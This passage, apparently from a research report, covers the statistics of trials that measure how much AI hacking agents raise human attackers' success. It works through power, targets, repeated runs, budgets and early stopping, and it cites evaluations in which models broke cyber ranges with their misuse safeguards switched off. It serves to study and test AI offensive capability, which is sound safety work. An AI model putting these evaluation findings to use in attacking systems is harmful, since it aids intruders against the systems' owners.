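For uplift, V is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.45, and the standard error is √(0.45/20) = 0.15. The true uplift of 0.30 is 2 standard errors from zero, which gives 52% power. Reaching 80% power requires 7.85 × 0.45/0.09 = 39.2 operators per condition, which rounds up to 40.

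| Contrast | True value | V | Standard error, n = 20 | Power, n = 20 | n per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift | +30 points | 0.45 | 15.0 points | 52% | 40 |
| Synergy (team minus agent) | +20 points | 0.48 | 15.5 points | 25% | 95 |
| Additive interaction | −10 points | 0.69 | 18.6 points | 8% | 542 |
| Excess over independent attempts | +2 points | 0.43 | 14.7 points | 5% | about 8,500 |

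The excess multiplies two of the success rates together, so its V is the team's variance, plus the operators' variance times (1 − pA)², plus the agent's variance times (1 − pH)². A power of 5% is what the test would have if there were no effect, so a trial of this size gives almost no information about whether operator and agent do better together than they would working separately.

The additive interaction needs nearly 14 times the sample that uplift does. It is a third the size of the uplift, which multiplies the required sample by nine, and the variance of the extra condition multiplies it by another 1.5. Its standard error is only about a quarter larger than the uplift's, well short of double, partly because the success rate with neither partner present is zero, so that condition adds no sampling error, and partly because uplift already compares two single conditions instead of averaging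 over four. Even so, 542 per condition means 1,084 operators, who would cost more than $2 million at the $2,000 fee that the university penetration-testing trial paid each professional.

Interactions of about this size do appear in trials with enough people. Walwyn and colleagues describe a trial of two kinds of text message for smokers, one meant to strengthen their ability to quit and the other their opportunity. After a month, 41% of those who got neither kind had stopped smoking, against 43% for either kind alone and 31% for both together. The interaction is −14 points, with a standard error of about 5 points if the 1,310 smokers in the analysis were split equally between the groups. With 20 smokers per group, the standard error would have been 22 points.

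Researchers who borrow a formula should check which test it assumes. Pashley and colleagues' sample-size formula assumes a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction. It uses 1.645 instead of 1.96, which would reduce the uplift sample from 40 operators per condition to 31. A one-sided test may suit uplift, where the worry is that the agent helps attackers, but it suits the additive interaction badly because the interaction's sign is uncertain.

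All these figures assume that each operator makes one attempt on one target. Giving each operator several targets changes the calculation, as the next section shows.

### Where the normal approximation fails

The formulas treat an observed success rate as if it could take any value, but a group of 20 operators can only produce a whole number of successes from 0 to 20. With so few possible results, the p-value depends heavily on the choice of test. Suppose the observed rates in the 40-operator trial exactly match the true rates, with 6 successes out of 20 for operators alone and 12 out of 20 for teams. Dividing the difference by the standard error in the table gives 2.0 and p = 0.046. The ordinary chi-squared test, which pools the two groups to estimate the variance, gives p = 0.057. Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.11.

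Fisher's test avoids the normal approximation. It takes the 18 successes among 40 operators as fixed and calculates the probability that chance alone would split them between the groups at least as unevenly as 6 and 12. Because few splits are possible, the test's threshold can rarely be exactly 5% and is otherwise stricter, which reduces its power. With 20 operators per condition, power calculated from the probabilities of all possible pairs of results is 35% for Fisher's test and 46% for the chi-squared test when detecting the uplift, compared with the formula's 52%. For synergy, Fisher's test has 14% power, compared with the formula's 25%.

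With the usual correction for Fisher's test, 80% power requires about 49 operators per condition for uplift, up from 40, and 107 for synergy, up from 95. The proportional increase shrinks as the sample grows. Fisher's test compares two groups, so it doesn't fit the additive interaction, which involves three, but the normal approximation is accurate at 542 operators per condition.

The approximation is worst when success is rare. If the true rate for operators alone is 5%, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 succeeds. The estimated variance for that group is then zero, even though the true variance is not. Fisher's test still works, but the difference from 0 out of 20 is significant only with at least 5 successes out of 20 in the team condition.

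A simulation handles all of this without special formulas. Researchers can simulate several thousand trials from the success rates they expect, run the planned test on each one, and count how many come out significant. Gelman told a reader of the 2018 post that he trusts simulation more than formulas and uses the formulas to understand the problem. Both methods are quick, and a large difference between their results suggests that the trial is too small for the formula.

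### The minimum detectable effect

A power calculation starts from an assumed effect. When the number of operators is already fixed, it makes more sense to work backwards and find the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect the trial would detect with, say, 80% power. By Gelman's rule, this is about 2.8 standard errors.

In the 40-operator trial, the minimum detectable uplift is 2.8 times the standard error of 15 points, or 42 points. The standard error depends on the team's success rate, and allowing for that lowers this to 40 points. If operators alone succeed 30% of the time, teams would have to succeed about 70% of the time. Doubling the trial to 40 per condition reduces the minimum detectable uplift to 30 points, and 160 per condition reduces it to 15.

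The minimum detectable effect is easily confused with the smallest estimate that would be significant, which here is 1.96 × 15, or about 29 points. If the true uplift is 29 points, the trial has only a 50% chance of a significant result, because half of the possible estimates fall below 29.

A team's success rate cannot exceed 100%, which limits how large the additive interaction can be. If the partners succeed 30% and 40% of the time alone, the interaction cannot exceed +30 points. Even if every team succeeded, a trial with 20 attempts per condition would have 52% power to detect it, so no positive interaction reaches 80% power. A negative interaction reaches 80% power only if teams succeed about 21% of the time, which is worse than either partner working alone. A test for the additive interaction with 20 attempts per condition will therefore probably be non-significant, whatever the true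 interaction is.

This calculation is most useful before recruitment, when researchers can still ask whether an effect of that size is believable and whether a smaller one would matter. If a government would restrict an AI model that raised attackers' success rate by 15 percentage points, a null result from a trial that can only detect a 40-point increase should not reassure it.

### Why the base success rate matters

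The base success rate, which is the rate for operators working alone, affects the required sample differently depending on whether researchers describe the agent's effect as a gain in percentage points or as a multiple of that rate. The table gives the sample per condition for 80% power by the normal formula, first for an uplift of 30 points and then for an agent that doubles the success rate.

| Success rate, operators alone | n to detect +30 points | n to detect a doubling |
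|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 2,316 |
| 5% | 24 | 432 |
| 15% | 33 | 118 |
| 30% | 40 | 40 |
| 45% | 38 | 14 |

Detecting a fixed gain in percentage points takes fewer operators when the base rate is close to zero, because p(1−p) is small there, although the approximation is poor in that part of the table. Detecting a fixed ratio takes far more, because doubling a very small rate adds very little. Low base rates usually cause trouble for this second reason. An agent is unlikely to lift operators from 1% to 31% on a hard target, and hardly any trial could detect a lift from 1% to 2%. High base rates limit how much the agent can add. If operators already break a target 85% of the time, the most it can add is 15 points.

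Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, despite planning their sample carefully. They randomly gave 153 novices either internet access alone or internet access plus language models, and had them work on laboratory tasks for eight weeks. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. The researchers expected success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give 90% power. (The formula gives a similar number for the one-sided test they used, and about 89 for a two-sided test.) The actual rates were much lower, with 5 of 76 people (6.6%) succeeding without the models and 4 of 77 (5.2%) with them.

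At that base rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. Its power to detect even a tripling was 73%. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, which was closer but still too optimistic. Hong and colleagues attribute the shortfall to laboratory protocols that proved harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. However, they had overestimated the difficulty of growing cells in culture, which more than half of the participants without models managed to do.

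The same uncertainty applies to hacking trials. The newer agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested easily solved the harder challenges that almost everyone failed in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, so an estimate of the agent's success rate goes out of date quickly. Researchers can easily update it by running the agent on the target shortly before the trial. Checking the human rate is harder, because anyone who takes part in a pilot can't take part in the trial itself.

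## Counting operators, targets and repeated runs

The power calculations so far gave each operator one attempt on one target. Researchers who recruit 20 skilled people per condition will usually want more data from each, so they might have everyone attack five targets. Each condition then has 100 attempts, but these are not independent, because a strong operator tends to do well on all five targets, and an agent that helps on one target may be useless on the next. The standard error of the uplift therefore falls much less than it would with 100 independent observations per condition, which would reduce it from 15 points to 6.7.

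### Three sources of variation

Suppose n operators work alone, n others work with the agent, and all of them attack the same m targets once each. The variance of the estimated uplift is

τ²/m + 2σo²/n + 2σe²/(nm)

and the standard error is its square root.

τ is the standard deviation of the true uplift across the targets that the researchers could have used. If the average uplift is 30 points and τ is 0.20, about two thirds of such targets have an uplift between 10 and 50 points, and on about one in fifteen the agent makes operators less successful. σo is the standard deviation of operators' skill, meaning how much their long-run success rates differ within a condition. σe covers everything else, mainly the luck of a single attempt, but also any tendency of particular operators to suit particular targets.

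The operator and noise terms have a factor of 2 because each condition has its own operators, and both groups add error. The target term doesn't have this factor because both groups attack the same targets. A hard target lowers both success rates, and this shared effect cancels out of the difference, leaving only the variation in uplift across targets.

When each attempt ends in success or failure, σo² + σe² is about p(1−p). In the 40-operator trial this is 0.21 for operators alone and 0.24 for teams, or 0.225 on average. If differences in skill account for a fifth of that average, σo² is 0.045 and σe² is 0.18. If we also assume that τ is 0.20, the three terms for 20 operators per condition and five targets are 0.0080, 0.0045 and 0.0036. The standard error is then 12.7 percentage points, nearly twice the 6.7 that independent attempts would give. The 100 attempts in each condition give about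 as much precision as 28 independent ones.

Treating all attempts as independent can produce false positives. If the agent had no effect on average but helped on some targets and hurt on others, with τ = 0.20, this analysis would report a significant uplift in about 30% of trials instead of 5%.

The original 40-operator trial had one target, so its standard error of 15 points and power of 52% apply only to uplift on that target. When the same data are used to estimate average uplift across similar targets, the formula gives a standard error of 25 points and power of 22%.

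Psychologists have long had the same problem with experiments in which a sample of people responds to a sample of words or faces. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, extend their 2014 work on power in such experiments and give a power formula for each of 15 designs. The variance above is their result for the design in which each participant sees one condition and each target appears in both. They code the conditions as +1 and −1, so τ² is four times their variance component for targets. They argue that averaging over the stimuli and analysing only the people produces findings that fail to replicate with new stimuli.

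### The plateau from too few targets

Adding operators shrinks the second and third terms of the variance but leaves τ²/m unchanged. With τ = 0.20 and four targets, τ²/m is 0.01, so the standard error cannot fall below 0.10. An effect must be 2.8 standard errors to be detected with 80% power, so no number of operators gives 80% power for an average uplift below 28 points. For a true uplift of 20 points, power cannot exceed 52%. The table uses the variances assumed above.

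| Operators per condition | Standard error, 4 targets | Smallest uplift with 80% power, 4 targets | Standard error, 16 targets | Smallest uplift with 80% power, 16 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.7 points | 47 points | 11.7 points | 33 points |
| 20 | 13.8 | 39 | 9.0 | 25 |
| 40 | 12.0 | 34 | 7.3 | 20 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 30 | 6.0 | 17 |
| Unlimited | 10.0 | 28 | 5.0 | 14 |

Twenty operators per condition on 16 targets give a more precise estimate than any number of operators on four targets. Ten per condition on 16 targets give the same precision as 48 per condition on four.

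The 28-point limit is optimistic because it assumes that the researchers know τ. In practice they have to estimate it from the same four targets. Even with unlimited operators, the analysis is then a t-test on four uplifts, and the estimate must be at least 3.18 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of 1.96. This raises the smallest uplift detectable with 80% power to more than 40 points. Judd and colleagues use the t distribution in their power calculations for this reason.

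In one of their examples, the effect is half a standard deviation, each of the eight targets appears in only one condition, and differences between targets make up 30% of the total variance. By their formula, power in this case cannot exceed about 20%, however many people take part. They suspect many researchers believe that power depends only on the number of participants, and they cite a review that found an average of 80 participants and 12 targets per study in one field.

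Each operator can attempt only a limited number of targets, but different operators can attempt different ones. In the trial with 20 operators per condition and four targets, researchers could split the 40 operators into five groups of eight, give the agent to half of each group, and assign each group its own four targets. Each operator still makes four attempts, but the trial now covers 20 targets and the standard error falls from 13.8 points to 10.5. Judd and colleagues recommend such designs when each response is a heavy burden on the participant, as it is in hacking sessions. The drawback is having to build 16 more targets.

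### Repeated agent runs

Agent runs are cheap, but running the agent many times on one target does not make up for a shortage of targets. With fifty runs at a true success rate of 40%, researchers can estimate the agent's rate on that target with a standard error of 7 percentage points, but they learn very little about its rate on any other. AISI, for example, had GPT-5.5 attack two simulated networks. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, it completed the whole attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts and never completed the one on an industrial control system. Researchers could not have predicted the second result by running more attempts on the corporate network.

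*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports experiments in which a small coding agent attempted each of 128 programming tasks eight times and succeeded in 19.5% of all runs. It failed all eight runs on 83 tasks and succeeded in all eight on 10. If every task had the same 19.5% success rate, the agent would fail all eight runs on about 23 tasks by chance, and it would almost certainly not succeed in all eight on any. The published figures imply that its success rate differed between tasks with a standard deviation of about 32 points. Fifty runs on one of these tasks would therefore estimate the agent's average success rate on such tasks with a standard error of about 32 points, while one run on each of 50 tasks would reduce it to 5.6 points.

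Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, simulated an agent that attempts 20 tasks 20 times each, with every task's success rate drawn at random between 0 and 1. The average success rate was 0.4825. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, but accounting for which runs belong to which task gives 0.073. Almost all of the larger figure comes from differences between tasks, as the randomness of the runs alone would contribute only 0.020. Unlimited runs per task would reduce the expected standard error only from about 0.068 to 0.065, because there would still be only 20 tasks.

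By the same arithmetic, it is better to use many tasks with few runs each. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, calculate that 400 runs spread over 100 tasks have a 68% lower standard error than 400 runs spread over 10. They assume that the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, or 83% of the total. In their own measurements on two benchmarks, that share was between 30% and 77%, but even at 30% the standard error would be 61% lower. Elsewhere the same paper recommends a standard error that treats every run as independent, which Milletarì and Kundu warn against.

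Differences between targets also limit what an attacker gains by retrying. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on 500 software bugs. One agent fixed 34.4% of the bugs in a single attempt and 52.9% within five. If the bugs had been equally hard, it would have fixed 88% within five.

Repeated runs still help researchers estimate synergy, because they reduce the noise in the agent-alone rate. Suppose 20 teams and the agent alone attack the same five targets, and synergy differs between targets with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the team's advantage over the agent is about 15.5 percentage points with four agent runs per target (20 in all), and 11.4 with 50 runs per target. More runs would help little, since even unlimited runs would give 11.0.

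The agent may also be a sample. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and passes its commands to the computer. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliably 22 benchmarks rank agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of particular combinations of model and scaffold, but 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the models alone, which should hold for other scaffolds too. Where there were few scaffolds, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097. A hacking trial that uses one model in one scaffold estimates the uplift from that combination, not from AI agents in general, however many targets it includes.

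### When targets can be treated as fixed

If the conclusion concerns only the targets in the trial, τ²/m drops out of the variance. With 20 operators per condition and five targets, the standard error then falls from 12.7 points to 9.0. The 100 attempts per condition are equivalent to 56 independent ones, because each operator still makes five of them.

This is fair when the targets are the whole population of interest, as when a company only wants to know whether the agent helps its testers break into its own five systems. It is also fair when researchers want to know which of two agent versions does better on a standard set of challenges, provided they claim no more than that.

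The report's conclusions about attackers in general are not justified, because the trial by Aguirre and colleagues used only three series of challenges. Adding another thousand participants would have made the estimate of uplift on those three more precise, but would have provided no evidence about uplift on a fourth.

*New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US standards institute NIST about its guide to AI evaluation statistics, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

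The standard error depends on whether a score is meant to describe only the tasks tested or similar tasks as well. In one session, the coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* made 512 runs, four on each of the 128 tasks. The standard error is 1.0 point for its score on those tasks and about 3.0 points, calculated from the published variances, for its average on similar tasks. The usual formula for independent runs gives 1.75 points, which is too large for the tested tasks and too small for similar ones.

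When the targets are fixed, extra runs keep improving the estimate. Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score on the same 500 bugs varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between its best and worst runs. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, nine runs per agent are enough to detect a 2-point difference with 80% power.

Treating targets as a random sample is an assumption too. Researchers choose targets because they are interesting, affordable or already built, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. A standard error that includes τ usually reflects the uncertainty better than one that omits it, but it may still be too small. The simplest solution is to report both standard errors and state which population each refers to.

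### Estimating power by simulation

The variance formula assumes that every operator attempts every target and that the noise is the same everywhere. Real trials have dropouts and targets that nobody breaks. A simulation can include both and also tests the planned analysis. The recipe below is for uplift.

1. Choose the average success rates for operators alone and for teams, the spread of difficulty between targets, and values for τ and σo. Convert them to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success), so that no simulated probability can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Check that the average rates still come out at the intended percentages.
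2. Draw m targets at random, each with its own difficulty and its own uplift.
3. Draw 2n operators at random, each with his or her own skill, and assign half of them to each condition.
4. Calculate the probability of success for every operator on every target, and draw a success or a failure with that probability. Delete some results if operators are likely to drop out.
5. Fit the exact model that the pre-registered plan specifies, and record the estimated uplift, its standard error and its p-value.
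6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 2,000 times. The share of significant estimates is the power. Count separately the significant estimates that have the wrong sign.
7. Repeat the whole procedure for a grid of values of n, m, τ and the average uplift, including an average uplift of zero.

With 2,000 repetitions, an estimated power of 80% has a standard error of about 0.9 points, which is precise enough for planning. For 20 operators per condition, five targets, τ = 0.20 and a true uplift of 30 points, the formula gives 66% power. A simulation should give somewhat lower power if the model in step 5 accounts for the small number of targets. If the trial has an agent-alone condition, step 4 also has to generate the agent's runs on each target.

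If the analysis is sound, about 5% of the runs with zero uplift should produce a significant result. If the share is closer to 30%, the model probably doesn't account for differences between targets. An ordinary t-test on operators' average scores has this flaw, because it accounts for variation between operators but not between targets. Judd and colleagues describe another version of the mistake, fitting a model that treats each participant's targets as if no other participant had faced them.

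A suitable model lets skill vary between operators, and difficulty and uplift vary between targets. Small samples may not support all of these terms. Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, analysed 33 skilled attackers from the experiments by Beltz and colleagues and counted how often each person used each of 11 kinds of technique. That gave 363 data points from only 33 people, and the sample was too small for a model in which effects differ from person to person. A simulation would reveal such a problem before recruitment, when researchers can still simplify the model or add targets.

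### Where the variance guesses come from

The total noise, measured by the standard deviation of the data, is often easier to predict than the effect (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026, *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*).

The share of that noise that comes from operators is harder to establish. In the data that Kim and colleagues analysed, stable differences between people accounted for 25.5% of the variance in technique counts. That is close to the fifth assumed above, but it describes technique counts rather than success rates. IARPA (2025), the research agency of the US intelligence services, describes an experiment in which 34 people each attacked a simulated network in two one-hour sessions. Researchers can use data like these to calculate the correlation between operators' first and second results. With so few people the estimate is imprecise, since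 an observed correlation of 0.2 would be compatible with true values from about −0.15 to 0.5.

τ is the hardest to guess and, with few targets, matters most. Researchers can start from the range of uplifts that they would find believable. If they expect nearly all targets to show an uplift between −10 and +70 points, τ is about 0.20. If they expect every value between 0 and 60 points to be equally likely, it is 0.17. Past trials offer some guidance. If the novices' uplifts on the three series in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues were 18, 0 and 0 points, their standard deviation would be about 10 points, but three values, one of them itself a noisy estimate, are hardly enough to settle the matter.

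Running a small pilot to get these numbers doesn't work, as Gelman and colleagues explain using a pilot of a medical treatment with 100 patients in each group. Of the treated patients, 94% survive, against 90% of the others, so the estimated effect is 4 points with a standard error of 4. If the true effect is 1 point, a main trial planned around the 4-point estimate needs 16 times as many patients as the researchers calculated. Detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect takes another 16 times as many, or about 250 times the calculated number.

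Hacking pilots are smaller still. With five operators per condition on one target and a true uplift of 30 points, the standard error is 30 points, and the pilot could easily produce any estimate from −29 to +89. A pilot on four targets also gives a poor estimate of τ. Even if it measured the uplift on each target perfectly and found a standard deviation of 0.20 across targets, the 95% interval for the true τ would run from 0.11 to 0.75. Pilots are still useful for checking that the range works, that operators understand the instructions, and that some but not all of them succeed within the time limit.

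Gelman and colleagues suggest starting from the effect the treatment would have when it works as intended, rather than from a pilot, and then reducing it to account for people for whom it works less well. They halve it once because real effects will range from zero up to the intended effect, and again because they assume by default that the treatment does nothing for half the people. An agent that ideally adds 40 percentage points to the success rate would then add 10 on average. On a single target where operators alone succeed 30% of the time, this raises the required sample from 21 operators per condition to 354. Their default comes from medicine and social science, and it may be too pessimistic for an agent that can break targets without help. It is most useful as one end of the grid in step 7, with the effect the researchers hope for at the other.

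A guess at τ from an older trial also goes out of date as agents improve. Once teams succeed on every target, the uplift on each target is the share of operators who fail on it when working alone, so τ is the standard deviation of the solo success rate across targets.

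## Spending a fixed budget on precision

Research teams usually know their budget before they know how many operators they need, so they have to get as much precision as they can from it. The examples below use prices from the trial by Lin and colleagues, $2,000 per operator and about $180 for ten hours of their cheaper agent. At these prices, the 40-operator trial costs $80,000 in fees and about $7,200 in agent runs, or about $87,200 in total, excluding the cost of building the target.

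### Dividing attempts between conditions

List, Sadoff and Wagner (2011), in *So you want to run an experiment, now what?*, give the rule for dividing a budget between two conditions with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀ and costs per attempt c₁ and c₀:

n₁/n₀ = (σ₁/σ₀) × √(c₀/c₁)

Adding one attempt to a condition with n attempts lowers the variance of its average by about σ²/n², where σ² is the variance of a single attempt's outcome. If each attempt costs c dollars, the reduction per dollar is σ²/(n²c). If this were larger in one condition, moving money there would make the estimate more precise, so the best split of the budget makes it equal in both.

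For synergy, the team and agent-alone conditions have the same standard deviation (0.49), so the best ratio of agent runs to operators depends only on their prices and equals the square root of the price ratio. An operator costs about 11 times as much as an agent run, so the trial should have about three agent runs per operator. Because of the square root, the ratio changes slowly with price. It is a little under two for Lin and colleagues' more expensive agent and about six for a $50 run, which is what OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed for its fastest solution of a very hard range (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). The ratio reverses when operators are cheaper than agent runs. Tang and colleagues paid their contestants $10 each, while their best agent set-up cost $96, so at those prices a trial should have about three operators per agent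 run.

For uplift, an equal split is close to ideal because the two groups of operators cost nearly the same and vary by nearly the same amount. When prices are equal, a 2:1 split needs 12% more participants for the same power and a 3:1 split needs 33% more, according to a medical commentary, *Does nirsevimab prevent lower respiratory infections caused by respiratory syncytial virus?* Large price differences make an unequal split worthwhile. In an example from *Optimal Design of Experimental Studies Under Condition- and Unit-Specific Cost Structures* (Shen and Kelcey, 2023), participants cost $90 in one group and $10 in the other, and reaching 80% power takes $19,700 with equal groups and about $16,000 with the best split.

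The table applies this to the 40-operator trial. Power is for the single target, by the normal formula.

| Operators alone | Teams | Agent-alone runs | Cost | Power, uplift | Power, synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | $87,200 | 52% | 25% |
| 20 | 20 | 100 | $101,600 | 52% | 38% |
| 16 | 24 | 100 | $102,320 | 51% | 43% |
| 0 | 31 | 108 | $87,020 | none | 52% |
| 0 | 40 | 133 | $111,140 | none | 62% |
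| 0 | 40 | Unlimited | – | none | 73% |

Eighty extra agent runs cost $14,400 and raise the power for synergy from 25% to 38% without affecting the power for uplift. Moving four operators into the team condition adds another 5 percentage points and costs almost nothing, because both contrasts use the team's success rate. *Evaluating the efficiency of platform trials relative to stand-alone trials*, a simulation study of antibiotic trials, tests a similar rule, in which a control group shared by k comparisons gets √k times as many participants as each of the other groups.

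The last three rows suit researchers who only want to estimate synergy and already know that the agent does better than operators alone. Synergy is then the team's rate minus the agent's, so the human-alone condition is unnecessary. With all 40 operators in teams, adding agent runs raises power towards a limit of 73%, which is set by the sampling error in the 40 team results. Reaching 70% takes about 500 agent runs, which cost $90,000. The 40 teams also use up the whole original budget, leaving no money for agent-alone runs. Within that budget, the best split is 31 teams and 108 agent runs, which doubles the original power.

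This design cannot estimate uplift, the additive interaction or the excess over independent attempts, and it cannot test the assumption that the agent alone outperforms operators alone. If operators alone would succeed 50% of the time, the true synergy is 10 points, but the trial's estimate will be about 20. The researchers therefore need good evidence that the agent outperforms operators of this skill on this target under this time limit.

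The agent runs also have to be independent of one another and comparable with the team sessions. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use progress that another model had already made on a target, so researchers have to restore the target before every run. They should also spread the runs over the same weeks as the operators' sessions and fix the model version. Anthropic had not released a new model, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview that completed a range no model had solved before.

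### Avoiding targets that everyone fails or solves

A floor effect occurs when nearly everyone fails a target, and a ceiling effect when nearly everyone solves it. Either hides what the agent contributes, but a ceiling that affects only one group is more misleading because it can create an interaction. Suppose the agent raises newcomers' solve rate from 30% to 60% on a target that experienced operators solve 95% of the time without it. The experienced operators can gain at most 5 points, so the difference in uplift is at least 25 points, even if the agent would help both groups equally on a harder target.

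Challenges can go from too hard to too easy for a synergy trial within months. Nearly all participants failed the harder challenges in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which ended in January 2026. In a retest that Sperisen and colleagues published in June, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, solved each of those challenges in under an hour using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, models available in April. The prompts contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and people stepped in only when a process hung. A synergy trial on those challenges would now fail because a team cannot beat an agent that always succeeds.

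Harder targets may not stay hard for long either. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls than AISI's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Experts had spent five months building the range, according to Faisal, and AISI had expected it to hold for some time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, as *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) also reports. The 95% interval for its true success rate is 74% to 100%, so human-agent synergy on this range could be at most 26 percentage points.

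One remedy is to restrict the agent, as AISI does by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task in its short cyber tasks. Without a limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to estimate how long a task they can manage. AISI acknowledges that the limit understates what they can do. In a synergy trial, restricting the agent makes the operator look more valuable than they would be to anyone who can pay for more tokens.

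Researchers can also record a graded outcome instead of success or failure. One of AISI's ranges, a simulated corporate network, divides the attack into 32 steps, and AISI reports the average number completed. Such a score still distinguishes the conditions when nobody finishes, but it doesn't help when everybody finishes. The steps may also differ greatly in difficulty.

The third remedy is to screen targets with the agent just before the trial. Ten runs on each of ten candidates cost $18,000, and researchers could keep the targets that the agent solves in three to seven of the ten runs. They should then discard those runs and estimate the agent's success rate from new ones, because some targets pass the screen by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a target will solve it in seven or fewer of ten runs about 7% of the time. The trial's conclusions will apply only to targets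 of moderate difficulty for that agent.

### Testing operators' skill beforehand

Some of the noise comes from differences in participants' skill, which researchers can measure before the trial starts. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025), which covers the same series of experiments as the paper by Beltz and colleagues, describes a skill test that decided who could take part and in which division. Researchers can also use the score as a covariate, a variable measured beforehand that the analysis adjusts for. If the covariate explains a share R² of the variance in outcomes, adjusting for it multiplies that variance by about 1 − R².

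If skill accounts for a fifth of the variance, as assumed earlier, even a perfect skill test would reduce the standard error of the uplift in the 40-operator trial only from 15 points to 13.4. A more realistic test, whose scores have a correlation of 0.7 with true skill, removes about 10% of the variance and raises power from 52% to 56%. Adding about four operators would raise power by the same amount and cost roughly $9,000. Testing 40 people for an hour at $200 an hour costs $8,000, which is only slightly less.

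The skill test improves precision more when each operator attacks several targets, because averaging over targets reduces the effect of luck but leaves differences in skill. With 20 operators per condition and five targets, it reduces the standard error from 12.7 points to 11.8. Getting the same reduction by recruiting would take about 15 more operators and cost $30,000. Shen and Kelcey's example assumes that covariates explain half the variance, which would be optimistic when the outcome is a single success or failure.

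Researchers can also use the scores to assign operators. If 20 of the 40 operators are experienced and simple randomisation splits everyone into two conditions of 20, one condition will get at least 13 of the experienced operators in about one trial in nine. List and colleagues recommend blocking, which means sorting participants into groups with similar characteristics and randomising within each group. Blocking requires no further data once the scores exist. Operators have to take the test before assignment and without AI, or the scores will partly measure their chatbots. Blocking does not help with synergy in the design with 40 teams and no human-alone condition, because that design has no second group of operators to balance against the first.

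A stronger way to remove differences in skill is to have every operator work under both conditions. *SaikoCTF* (Denker, Tinnel and colleagues, 2025) used this design to study whether planted cues change hackers' behaviour. It used two versions of each challenge, similar in purpose but different enough to limit learning, and varied the order of conditions between two groups. If 40 operators each made one attempt alone and one with the agent on matched targets, the standard error of the uplift on those targets would be 9.5 points, compared with 10.6 for 80 operators making one attempt each. However, operators who start with the agent may learn from it and then do better alone, which would shrink the measured uplift. List and colleagues warn that such effects can make the design estimate something different from a comparison between separate groups.

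### More targets or longer sessions

An operator hired for ten hours can spend them on one target or divide them among several. Denker and colleagues fitted ten time-limited challenges, along with questionnaires, into 11 hours per participant.

Long sessions are more realistic and make a floor effect less likely, but they leave time for fewer targets, and a trial with few targets soon reaches the plateau described in the previous section. With τ = 0.20 and 20 operators per condition, one ten-hour target gives 22% power to detect an average uplift of 30 points across similar targets, while five two-hour targets give 66%. Shorter sessions may reduce the uplift, because operators run out of time before the agent's help makes a difference. Even so, five targets give more power than one unless the uplift falls by half, to 15 points.

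Building costs complicate the choice. List and colleagues give a formula for experiments that sample people in clusters, such as villages, where each new cluster has a fixed cost. The same reasoning applies if each target gets its own q operators working alone and q working with the agent. The variance of the average uplift is then (τ² + 0.45/q) divided by the number of targets, and the best value of q is

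q = √(0.45/τ²) × √(cost of a new target / cost of two operators)

Two operators, one of them with the agent, cost $4,180. With τ at 0.20, q is about 7 if a target costs $20,000 to build and between 1 and 2 if it costs $1,000. List and colleagues note that the total budget does not appear in the formula, so extra money is best spent on more targets, with the same number of operators on each. If automated range building lowers the cost of a target, the best number of operators per target falls.

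### Looking at the results early

Researchers can save money by analysing the results partway through and stopping if the answer is already clear. They need a stricter threshold to do this, because testing at the usual 5% level both halfway and at the end produces a false positive about 8% of the time when there is no real effect.

A common solution is the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which makes the first test very strict. With one look at the halfway point, the estimate has to be at least 2.80 standard errors from zero to stop the trial, or at least 1.98 to be significant at the end. The rule adds less than 1% to the sample needed. Suppose researchers plan for 80 operators, which gives 80% power for an uplift of 30 points on one target, and check the results after 40. The trial stops early about 21% of the time and saves about $84,000 when it does.

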